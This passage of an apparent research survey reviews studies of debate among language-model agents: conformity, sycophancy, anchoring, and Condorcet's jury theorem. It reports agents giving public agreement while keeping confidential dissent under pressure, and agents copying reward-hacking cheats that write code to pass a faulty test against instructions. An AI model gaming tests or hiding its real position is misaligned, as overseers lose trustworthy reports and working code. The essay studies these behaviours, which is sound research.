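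Roughly the same share of verdicts changed in all four versions (10.4% to 11.8%), so other agents mainly affected the direction of the changes. With random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes went towards the random majority. Random verdicts also produced less unanimity than no verdicts, presumably because they pulled some judges away from the conclusion they would have reached alone.

The percentages in the last column don't divide the debate's effect into separate causes. A judge that would have changed its verdict on its own may still have been persuaded by other judges, or have copied them, in the debate. The short excerpts and the limit of 400 tokens (word fragments) per reply left little room for argument, so longer reasons might have had more effect.

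The experiment's biggest limitation is that it shows little about how debate affects the most contested programs. Shu dropped a program whenever any judge's reply didn't contain a readable verdict, which cut the sample from 600 to 323 after one round. Of the dropped programs, 31.1% had begun with a 4–3 vote, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. With that judge excluded, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3%, but that result covers only 298 programs. Shu found a similar rise on a smaller set of mathematics problems, from 73.8% to 97.2%.

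### Sorting individual changes of mind

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how individual agents change their answers. Five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions, and the analysis covers 1,040 on which they disagreed. Each agent then answered those questions again in three separate tests: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning. In 1,687 of the 5,200 agent-question pairs, the agent never changed its answer.

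| When the agent changed its answer | Pairs | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When asked to reconsider alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Not alone, but adopted a colleague's answer on seeing bare answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| In neither of those tests, but adopted a colleague's answer on seeing reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Reconsideration was again the largest source of change. Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% after seeing other answers and 51% after also seeing the reasoning. Hao and colleagues call the second row strict conformity, where the agent kept its answer alone but changed it after seeing the others' answers. This happened in 29.3% of the pairs where the agent kept its answer alone, but that figure probably overstates copying. Models' answers vary from run to run, so an agent that kept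 its answer once might have changed it on another try. In 581 pairs, the agent changed its answer alone but kept it after seeing the others' answers.

Changes that required reasoning were slightly more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. This doesn't prove that the reasoning was harmful, because agents that had already kept their answer twice were more likely to be right to begin with, so a change was more likely to replace a correct answer.

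How often agents change their answers without debate depends heavily on the prompt and the model. On a separate set of science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. On the main questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers alone and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Without a comparison group of agents that reconsider alone, researchers could mistake many of these changes for the influence of other agents.

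### When following the majority makes sense

Copying can be reasonable, because other agents' answers are evidence if those agents are usually right and don't all make the same errors. Hao and colleagues compared agents that had similar numbers of other agents agreeing with them. Agents with a wrong answer adopted an available right one 33% of the time, while agents with a right answer adopted a wrong one 24% of the time. But among agents that had kept a wrong answer when reconsidering alone, almost half had no other agent with the right answer to copy.

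Models also copy more when they can't check the answer themselves. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. After a model answered correctly, they told it that four others had all given the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer on 22.8% of general exam questions, 54.8% of hard science questions and 71.0% of questions about obscure facts. On the exam and science questions, more accurate models switched less often, while model size made no difference.

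Uncertainty also seems to matter for current frontier models. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six of them to choose a word to complete a sentence, then asked again after reporting that up to ten other participants had all picked the same alternative. When the alternative was a word the model sometimes chose unprompted, reporting ten participants raised its share of the model's choices by an average of 49 percentage points, ranging from 33 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average rise was 30 points for near-synonyms the model didn't choose unprompted, and zero for words with a very different meaning. The test used only ten sentences. Many of the blanks had several acceptable answers, so the results show that a unanimous group can sway these models between plausible options, but not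 that it can make them abandon answers they would otherwise get right.

Still, some copying has little to do with evidence. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open-weight models adopted a wrong answer 13.3% of the time when seven peers unanimously gave it. The rate fell to 4.2% when the prompt put the model in "Group Blue" and its peers in "Group Green", although the colours carried no information about who was reliable.

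The usual explanation for such behaviour is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever view a user expresses. Models may learn it in training, because people tend to reward agreeable answers. This habit may not carry over to other agents. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, the models followed majorities labelled as AI 17.4% of the time and majorities labelled as human 11.8% of the time. If the models had simply learned to defer to people, we would expect them to follow the human-labelled majorities more often.

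### Three ways for a small team to fail

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds on hard mathematics and exam questions. They used three small models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. Some teams debated, while others revised their answers alone or after reading reasoning about unrelated problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways in which debate failed:

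- Sycophantic conformity: agents adopt the most common answer from the previous round. The rate reached 85.5% for Qwen on the exam questions.
- Contextual fragility: reading other agents' reasoning throws an agent off a correct answer. Ministral abandoned 70% of its correct answers to the mathematics problems.
- Consensus collapse: at least one agent has the right answer, but the vote goes to a wrong one.

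Debate raised agreement among the Qwen and Llama agents by 8 to 21 percentage points compared with revising alone. Among the Ministral agents, it lowered agreement on mathematics from 55.2% to 42.3% and made almost no difference on the exam questions. Agents running on an easily confused model can therefore end up more divided after reading each other's work. Teams that debated scored lower than teams whose agents revised alone in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance.

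Agents conformed almost as often when they saw only a few colleagues as when they saw all of them. On mathematics, Qwen agents that saw two colleagues adopted the most common answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for those that saw all nine.

The evidence for consensus collapse is weaker on the exam questions. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, so one agent's correct answer doesn't mean that the team knew it. Lucky guesses are much less likely in mathematics, where at least one agent in the Ministral team gave the correct answer on 53.0% of problems, but correct answers won only 20.7% of the votes.

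### The pull of a model's own prior

In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found that language models debating medical diagnoses could become more confident than any of them had been at the start. In one run, the probability that the agents gave to COVID, the right diagnosis, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above any agent's starting value. This could not happen if agents only averaged their opinions, as in DeGroot's model.

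They explain this with an anchor, a fixed opinion that keeps pulling on an agent whatever its colleagues write. For an agent that sees one neighbour, the rule is

new opinion = old opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β × (anchor − old opinion)

Here α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β is the strength of the anchor's. Suppose two agents put the probability of a diagnosis at 0.5 and 0.6, both have an anchor of 0.9, α is 0.2 and β is 0.3. After one round they reach 0.64 and 0.67, which are closer together and above both starting values. With no anchor, they would have moved to 0.52 and 0.58.

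Copies of one model probably have similar anchors, so they could converge even if they had little influence on each other. This would fit the finding in *The Deliberative Illusion* that debating groups usually ended up at the underlying model's existing position. With equally little influence on each other, agents with different anchors would continue to disagree.

So far the evidence for anchors comes mainly from one older model. Pokharel and Dantu fitted the rule to some runs and used it to predict others. For Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024, the rule explained 44% of the variation in how opinions changed, compared with about 5% for simple averaging. It did no better than averaging for Qwen3-32B, and much worse for gpt-oss-20b. The study covered only ten diagnoses, and they acknowledge that they inferred the anchors from the agents' answers and did not find them inside the models. Every run also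 included a neighbour, so what looks like an anchor may be the change a model would make if it reconsidered alone.

### Agreeing only in public

An agent can also announce agreement without changing the answer it would give in private. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss decisions such as whether to promote an employee. In each round, an agent gave one answer for its partner to read and another that the prompt described as confidential. Some prompts gave one agent a reason to keep its partner happy, such as a future grant or a debt to a sponsor, but none told it to agree.

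That agent's public and confidential positions differed 2.8% of the time without such pressure and 39.9% of the time with it. The rate under pressure varied widely among the ten models, which included several of the strongest available in early 2026. It was over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60% to 67% for GPT-5.4 and 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. One agent explained confidentially that it had backed the promotion out of respect for its sponsor's influence, although it still thought the evidence was insufficient.

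Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat the confidential answers as the models' real beliefs, since a model may write whatever suits a confidential setting. The low rate without pressure also suggests that hidden dissent is uncommon in ordinary debates about exam questions or code, where nobody's career is at stake. But if agents represent people or organisations with something to lose, a public final vote may show more agreement than a secret one.

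*Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for hidden disagreement in four open models, with mixed results. It measured how strongly a model's internal activity still reflected a premise the model had given up under pressure. In Qwen3.5-4B, this trace was no weaker than in agents whose peers had agreed with them, but in a Llama model it was only 6% as strong. In two of the four models, merely mentioning a rival premise weakened the trace about as much as giving in did.

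### Copying a cheat

Agents can copy methods as well as answers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents could cheat by writing code just to satisfy the test, which the instructions forbade. With gpt-5.6-luna, the recent OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier work, 94% cheated if they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% if they had seen only honest work.

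This is different from following a majority, because one accepted cheat was enough to prompt copying. Agents seem to copy partly because they take the acceptance as permission. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. But the record also showed agents a method that worked, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw.

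Not all current models behave this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid's agents also didn't debate or vote, so the experiments show how behaviour spreads through shared work, which is only indirect evidence about debate.

### When a minority's reasons prevail

Vaid also found that honest agents could limit the spread of cheating by speaking up early. When the record showed one cheat with no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat, explaining that the test was faulty and that the rule forbade cheating, reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

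In ordinary question-answering, a lone correct agent helps less. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o agents the answers of four peers and controlled how many were right. The agents answered correctly 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. Hussain and Nielbo found that replacing one wrong peer with a correct one cut copying from 22.8% to 15.3% on exam questions. Soffer and colleagues found that a correct peer made almost no difference when it came from the same group as the wrong majority.

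Bad reasons can also persuade agents. Hao et al. had a single peer give a wrong answer on questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64.4% of the time when the peer only stated it, 78.2% when the peer added text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but wrong argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the answer less often with the empty text than without it (11.8% against 20.0%), but the wrong argument raised its rate to 37.2%.

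An agent needs some way to check reasons before it can tell good ones from bad ones. Hussain and Nielbo asked models to work through the question before responding to their peers. In exam subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer, they kept more of their right answers (up 7.2 points) and accepted more corrections (up 9.6 points). On the hard science questions and obscure facts, whenever one measure improved, the other got worse. In many conformity experiments, models have to answer immediately, so the results may overstate copying among models that normally reason first.

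More capable models may also give a minority's evidence more weight. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were known only to individual members. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models, but a single agent with all the facts was nearly perfect. A group can fail because members don't share what they know or because the others don't take it into account.

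Some groups don't converge at all. The agents that Qian studied rarely changed their positions on political and social questions. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three agents from different developers debated 1,754 questions for two rounds and still split 2–1 on 39.1% of them. The minority was right in about a quarter of those splits. The agents had also been given different roles, including a cautious auditor that was supposed to resist conformity, so the instructions may explain the disagreement as much as the mix of models does.

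## Testing whether model debate produces structure or sameness

A unanimous group passes every test for structured preferences, no matter how its members reached agreement. A coherent vote after debate is therefore not evidence that the agents came to share a view of what the question is about.

Suppose three agents start with Condorcet's cycle. A debate could remove it in several ways, which differ in how they affect S (the largest share of agents whose rankings fit one line) and A (the index of agreement on first choices):

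| | Rankings | Winner | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | xyz, yzx, zxy | none | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent 3 reverses its lower two options | xyz, yzx, zyx | y | 1 | 1/3 |
| Agent 3 copies agent 1 | xyz, yzx, xyz | x | 1 | 5/9 |
| Everyone adopts xyz | xyz, xyz, xyz | x | 1 | 1 |

When agent 3 only reverses its lower two options, the agents move no closer together overall. Each of the three contests still splits them two to one, so pairs of agents still disagree about two of the three contests on average. Only the pattern of their disagreement has changed, which is what advocates of meta-agreement predict. If everyone adopts xyz instead, the vote is coherent because the agents no longer disagree.

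In a panel of three, one member copying another's ranking is enough to raise S to 1. Any two strict rankings of three options fit a common line, so S is 1 whenever two members submit the same ranking.

The same contrast holds for connected claims. In the climate example, the agents can be lined up once agent 3 accepts b, yet pairs of agents still agree on only one claim in three on average. If everyone instead adopts agent 1's judgments, the agents can also be lined up, but they agree on every claim.

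### What a test would need to record

No published study seems to have measured single-peakedness or unidimensional alignment before and after a debate among language models. A suitable experiment could work like this:

1. Choose a question with at least four options, or a set of connected claims. Ask each agent privately for a full ranking or a complete set of judgments.
2. Ask each agent, also privately, which consideration most divides the options and where each option stands on it.
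3. Let the agents debate, then repeat both questionnaires with the same options.
4. Run the same agents for the same number of rounds without showing them one another's messages.
5. Compare how S′ (S adjusted for the number of options), A and the average disagreement between full rankings change in the two conditions. For judgments, compare how often the agents can be lined up and how many claims the average pair agrees on.

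If debate creates structure, S′ should rise more when the agents can read one another, without a matching rise in agreement. If debate only makes the agents more alike, S′ and agreement should rise together.

The questionnaire about dimensions is necessary because rankings can fit a dimension that nobody had in mind, as in Porello's committee. Agents share a dimension if they name the same one, put the options in the same order along it, and submit rankings that fit that order. The order they give is more informative than the name, since agents can use the same word to mean different things.

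Agents could copy a dimension from the transcript as easily as a ranking. Researchers could check for this by introducing a new option after the debate and asking each agent privately to place it on the dimension and rank it against the other options. The transcript would contain no answer to copy, so agents that had only copied should agree on the option's place less often than agents that understood the dimension.

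Researchers also need to know whether each agent has a stable ranking before debate. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that leading models of the time sometimes gave cyclic answers when they compared options in pairs, and that adding or removing an irrelevant option changed their preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model has several coherent orderings and uses different ones at different times, which would explain such inconsistency. Allowing for more than one ordering often improved predictions of the models' choices.

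If that is right, three copies of one model could produce Condorcet's cycle without any lasting disagreement. Asking each agent to rank the options several times before the debate would show how much its rankings vary without it.

### Agents that argue alone

List and colleagues acknowledged that people might arrive at a shared dimension by thinking separately. Language models may do much the same, so the test needs a condition in which each model deliberates alone.

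In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had agents built on six recent models play Korean citizens. The agents debated in groups of six, split evenly on a policy question, for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of them changed sides, and most groups ended with a clear majority. The agents also replied to one another more as the debate went on. But in five of the six models, groups ended with nearly the same average split when each agent saw only its own earlier contributions as when agents could read one another's.

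The control group should write as much as the debaters do, because composing arguments seems to shift agents' positions even when nobody replies. Repeating the survey without any writing isn't an adequate substitute. When agents running the main model, GPT-6-sol, did this, they changed 16% of their answers, and the groups stayed close to an even split.

The experiment also suggests that researchers should avoid reminding agents of their first answers. In every model, far fewer agents changed sides when Jang and colleagues restated an agent's starting position in one line. They used questions with only two options, so their results can't show what happens to S.

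A comparison group is especially important if researchers study only the questions on which the first vote produced a cycle, because almost any change will then look like an improvement. Even random changes can produce the result that meta-agreement predicts. If the three agents in the table kept their favourites and reordered the other two options at random, their rankings would be single-peaked three times out of four, with A still at 1/3.

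### Small panels and chance

Small panels often fit one line by chance. With random rankings, adding agents or options makes this much rarer:

| Number of agents | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 36% |
| 5 | 38% | 5% |
| 7 | 17% | 0.5% |

Alignment is even easier to get by chance. If three agents each pick at random one of the four consistent sets of judgments on the climate claims, they can be lined up in 58 of the 64 possible combinations.

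Real agents tend to have similar opinions, so they will fit one line more often than these figures, which assume random answers, suggest, even if debate has no effect. Researchers can still use panels of three if they run many and compare the share that fit one line with the share in the condition without peers.

### Copies of one model

Agents running on the same model may share a dimension before the debate begins. S would then start close to 1 and have little room to rise. A high score after the debate would be accurate, and the vote would be safe from cycles, but the debate would not be the reason S was high.

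Giving the copies different characters may not solve this. Jang and colleagues found that two simulated citizens of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same first and second options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. In the debates, groups finished close together on six of seven questions, whether they began entirely on one side, entirely on the other, or evenly split. Using different models seems to help more. In *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), agents representing different values tended to pick the same option in a child-welfare scenario. Running each agent on a different small model cut the concentration of first choices from 70.9% to 46.1%.

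However, similar starting points can't be the whole reason model groups agree. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) recreated 100 human group discussions of the Wason task, a well-known logic puzzle. Each agent began with the answer that one human participant had given before the discussion. The model groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 percentage points in one mode and 44 in another, and their consensus was unrelated to whether they were right.

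About a fifth of the people never posted, whereas nearly all the agents did. This could explain part of the gap, but the gap was almost the same when Shao compared only groups with matched participation. The task was a logic puzzle with a right answer, so the result is evidence of extra agreement but doesn't show whether the agents would have structured their disagreement on a question of values.

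### Matching reasons to rankings

The closest existing measurement comes from political science. The Deliberative Reason Index, which Dryzek and Bächtiger developed with colleagues and applied to 19 human forums, measures whether people who share reasons also share preferences. Participants rate a list of statements about the topic, typically 20 to 40 of them, and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings and another between their rankings. The index is

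1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.2 and their rankings at 0.3, the gap is 0.1. A group in which every pair had that gap would score 0.8. People can disagree strongly and still score 1 if they disagree about the reasons to the same degree.

In *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026), groups of five agents discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies for two rounds. The agents ran on models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 1,980 runs, 660 were a control in which the agents only repeated the survey. Agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained about 0.029 on the index relative to the control, compared with a gain of 0.099 among the human participants. The uncertainty interval for the agents' gain just includes zero. The largest gain, about 0.24, came on a local question about a bridge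 in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

These debates produced little new structure, but they did not make the agents more alike. The average distance between the agents' survey answers rose slightly, from 6.5 to 6.8, while among the human participants it fell from 18.8 to 17.6. The agents disagreed much less than the humans from the start, partly because most groups consisted of copies of one model with the same instructions and, where possible, with random variation in their output turned off. Groups that mixed models started further apart, at about 9.5, but this was still only half the human figure.

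In a smaller pilot with 60 debates, Flechtner gave the agents viewpoints based on real participants' answers. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, well above the human level. During the debate, the agents came to agree more about the reasons but no more about the policies, and the index didn't improve. Flechtner takes this as a sign that models adjust their reasons to suit their preferences. That reading seems too strong, because such an adjustment should have raised the index. The prompt also told the agents to keep to their assigned viewpoints, which may be why their policy rankings hardly changed.

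The index also can't replace S. A group whose members give identical ratings and identical rankings scores 1, so the index needs a separate measure of diversity, which Flechtner provides. A group with a Condorcet cycle can also score 1. Suppose there are three reasons, each favouring a different option, and each agent rates the reasons in the same order as it ranks the options they favour. In Condorcet's cycle, every pair of rankings has a correlation of −0.5. The ratings then have the same correlation, so there is no gap between the two, even though the majority preferences are still cyclic.

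Because the agents ranked the policies before and after every run, the records should contain enough to calculate S and A. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, the benchmark study from which Flechtner drew the main results, also released its simulation software, so new runs would be possible. The survey prompt would be worth changing for these runs, because it showed agents their earlier ratings and rankings after each debate, and Jang and colleagues' results suggest that such reminders may discourage changes.

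### Blame in everyday dilemmas

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) directly examines the reasons agents give. Working mostly in pairs, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 1,000 contested posts from a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly. An agent could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or say it needed more information. Each debate ended when the agents agreed or after four rounds.

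When the agents answered simultaneously, they agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the dilemmas, depending on the pair. They agreed later on another 25% to 39% and never agreed on 9% to 17%. Another model tagged each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as honest communication or personal autonomy. Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured overlap as the number of values two explanations shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. For example, two explanations with five values each, three of them shared, would score 3/7.

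Among debates that began with a disagreement, the overlap between the agents' values rose by 30% to 60% when the agents came to agree, but by only 6% to 17% when they didn't. If debate often produced meta-agreement without agreement, we would expect the values to converge even when the verdicts still differed. There was little sign of that, so these results somewhat favour sameness over structure.

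The evidence is weak, though. An agent that changes its verdict has to justify the new one, and the easiest source to draw on is the explanation it has just read. The overlap could therefore be a result of the verdicts converging rather than the cause. Agents can also cite the same values without placing the options the same way. For example, two agents can both appeal to honesty but blame different people.

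The dilemmas also can't show whether debate removes contradictions from a vote. The agents didn't rank the verdicts, and two agents couldn't produce a majority cycle even if they had. Asking separately whether each party was to blame wouldn't help, because every combination of answers is consistent, including whichever one the majority gives.

The study gives a strong reason to collect answers simultaneously. When the agents spoke in turn, debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude went first, but about 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did. When they answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1% of dilemmas. If S were measured after agents had spoken in turn, it might mostly reflect the speaking order.

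### Tutors that vote twice

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, came closer to using the right kind of ballot. Four agents had to choose a reply to a simulated student working on a science question or a programming problem. Each agent had a different speciality: breaking the task into steps, correcting mistakes, encouraging the student or prompting reflection. Each proposed a reply, and all four criticised the proposals without knowing who had written them. They then voted, revised their own proposals and voted again.

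The leading proposal changed between the two votes in 56% to 70% of cases, depending on the voting rule. These rates alone don't show that discussion had a large effect, because picking one of the four proposals at random in the second vote would have changed the winner 75% of the time. Under the rule with the fewest changes, each agent divided 25 points among the proposals, and only 8% of the points moved on average. Many of the first votes must therefore have been close enough for small shifts to change the winner. Without a repeat vote on unrevised proposals, we can't tell how many changes would have happened anyway.

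The proposals also changed between the votes. In one example, a student suggested both "altitude" and "elevation" as the word for height above sea level. The encouraging agent first told the student that both were correct, then added after the criticism that "elevation" was more precise, and its share of the points rose from 7% to 16%. The voters may have wanted the same things throughout and preferred the better reply. So a new winner doesn't show that any voter's ranking of fixed options changed, let alone that the agents had found a shared dimension.

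One of the four voting rules required every agent to rank all four proposals, which provides the information needed to compute S. Qiu and Gill used this rule on 223 tutoring turns but report only which proposals won and how support shifted. If the agents had also re-ranked the original proposals after the criticism, the two sets of ballots could have been compared. If four agents ranked four options at random, their rankings would all fit one line only about 13% of the time, so a high rate after discussion would be hard to attribute to chance.

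## What discussion does to voter independence

On questions with a right answer, debate can also make a vote less reliable by making voters' opinions more alike. Majorities can be more reliable than individuals because people who think separately tend to make different mistakes, and the vote cancels many of them out. If discussion leads everyone to make the same mistake, even a unanimous vote may be little more reliable than one person's opinion.

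### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet, who noticed that majorities can run in a circle, also gave the classic argument for trusting them. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = the sum, for h from (n+1)/2 to n, of C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n−h)

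C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h voters from n. If three voters are each right with probability 0.6, exactly two of them can be right in C(3, 2) = 3 ways. Each way has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, for a total of 0.432. All three are right with probability 0.216, so the majority is right with probability 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648.

If voters are independent and each is right with probability p above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. At p = 0.6, it is 0.683 for five voters and about 0.98 for 101. When p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. For example, if three voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

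Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would reach a wrong majority less than once in a billion votes. Since real electorates are far from infallible, they take this as a sign that the theorem's assumptions are flawed, and they mainly blame the assumption of independence.

### Independent given what?

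In everyday speech, independent voters are people who make up their own minds. The theorem needs something different, which is that one voter's being right carries no information about whether another is right. Whether this holds depends on what we already know. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish four versions of independence by what each one holds fixed. All four conditions in the table assume that no voter's opinion causes another's:

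| What we hold fixed | When opinions are independent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing influences more than one voter |
| The right answer | The right answer is the only thing that influences more than one voter |
| Every common cause of the opinions | Always |
| Every common cause and the right answer | The right answer doesn't itself depend on the opinions, or on influences private to different voters |

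Jurors' votes are rarely independent outright, because two competent jurors will both tend to say "guilty" when the defendant is guilty. Standard versions of the jury theorem assume instead that votes are independent once the right answer is held fixed, but this is seldom true either. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and forbids them to talk to each other. If they all rely on the same misleading figures about the health of banks, they will probably all be wrong together. Preventing discussion therefore doesn't guarantee independence.

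### Following a leader

Still, many writers have thought that the theorem does not apply when voters discuss their choices before voting. John Rawls wrote in 1971 that votes are clearly not independent when the course of discussion influences people's views. Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld held in 1988 that the theorem applies only to choices that voters reach without group deliberation.

Discussion can make each voter more accurate but the majority less accurate. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all follow a speaker who is right 90% of the time, the majority is also right only 90% of the time. *Are good leaders truly good* finds a similar paradox in a formal model, where a reliable opinion leader can make the jury theorem fail, and concludes that good leaders may be bad for a democracy that aims at correct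 decisions.

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, replied that a shared influence need not destroy independence. In the example below, voters A and B both listen to a leader who is right 80% of the time and doesn't vote:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 26% | 24% | 24% | 6% |
| Leader wrong | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

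The two voters are each right 60% of the time, and both are right 36% of the time, which is 0.6 × 0.6. They are therefore independent of each other, even though each agrees with the leader 60% of the time, compared with the 56% expected by chance. Estlund contrasts them with voters who ignore the leader and are right only 55% of the time. Deference can thus make voters more accurate without making them less independent of each other.

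The votes in this example are exactly independent only because two effects happen to cancel. A and B always agree when the leader is wrong, and agree less often than chance would predict when the leader is right. Ordinary deference seems unlikely to produce that pattern. But if A and B decided separately after hearing the leader, and each was right as often as before in each case, they would both be right together 36.25% of the time. That is a correlation of only about 0.01, so Estlund's practical point still holds, at least for light deference.

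For voters who agree with the leader more than half the time, Estlund shows that the deference itself leaves independence intact if they are right at least as often as they agree with the leader. This test gets harder to pass as deference increases. Suppose a newspaper is right 70% of the time, and a reader votes with it on seven issues out of ten, picked no better than at random. The reader is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and fails the test. To pass, the reader would need to be right 70% of the time, which requires some skill at spotting when the newspaper is wrong. An agent that reads its colleagues' answers needs the same skill, and the conformity experiments suggest that models often lack it on questions they can't check for themselves.

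### Large groups that are fallible but better than small ones

Dietrich and Spiekermann deal with the many influences voters share by holding all of them fixed. They define a "problem" as the right answer together with every common cause of the votes, including shared evidence and theories, and the weather. Given the problem, votes are independent as long as they don't affect one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), discussion followed by a secret ballot can meet this condition, because whatever people learned from the discussion becomes part of the problem.

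This repair makes the theorem's other assumption harder to defend. Voters who are usually right may still be wrong more than half the time on problems where the evidence misleads them. Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are hard, and each voter is right 99% of the time on the easy ones and 49% of the time on the hard ones. A single voter is then right 74% of the time overall. A majority of 10,001 voters is almost always right on the easy problems but right on only about 2% of the hard ones, so it is right about 51% of the time, which is worse than a single voter.

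To exclude such cases, Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that voters' accuracy on a problem is at least as likely to exceed one half by any given amount as to fall below it by that amount. Larger groups are then at least as reliable as smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off at the share of easy problems, where voters are right more than half the time, plus half the share of problems where they are right exactly half the time. For instance, if voters are right 60% of the time on four-fifths of problems and 40% of the time on the rest, one voter is right 56% of the time, a majority of three 59%, and the majority in a very large group about 80%.

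Debate among language models can satisfy this kind of independence almost automatically. If the agents write their final answers simultaneously, from the same transcript and with separate random sampling, their votes are independent given the question, the transcript and the models. This independence guarantees little about accuracy. When the transcript contains a persuasive mistake, the problem is hard in Dietrich and Spiekermann's sense, and adding more agents who read it makes a wrong majority more likely. The benefit of discussion depends on whether it turns more hard problems into easy ones than the reverse.

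### Discussion as sharing evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, model how that could happen. Their model has two possible answers and a fixed set of sources, which can be facts, arguments or intuitions. Each source supplies a number whose sign shows which answer it favours and whose size shows how strongly. The numbers are noisy but tend to favour the correct answer. Each person has some of the sources, adds up their numbers and votes for the answer the total favours. In a discussion, each person shares each of their sources with some probability, and each listener absorbs a shared source with some probability.

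Suppose three people hold three pieces of evidence between them, worth +1, +1 and −3, where a positive number favours "yes":

| | Evidence before | Vote | Evidence after | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | +1 | yes | +1, +1 | yes |
| Person 2 | +1, +1 | yes | +1, +1, −3 | no |
| Person 3 | −3 | no | +1, +1, −3 | no |

The combined evidence favours "no" (the total is −1), but the first vote goes to "yes". This happens because persons 1 and 2 hold the same first piece of evidence, so it affects two votes, while person 3's much stronger evidence affects only one. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that voting also wastes evidence when two pieces are informative only in combination and nobody has both. In the example, discussion corrects the result even though person 1 never hears the decisive evidence.

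One proven jury theorem covers voting without discussion, and another covers voting after it. Under both, no group can be more accurate than someone who has all the evidence. With five sources, each of which points the wrong way about 31% of the time, the maximum accuracy is 86.8%.

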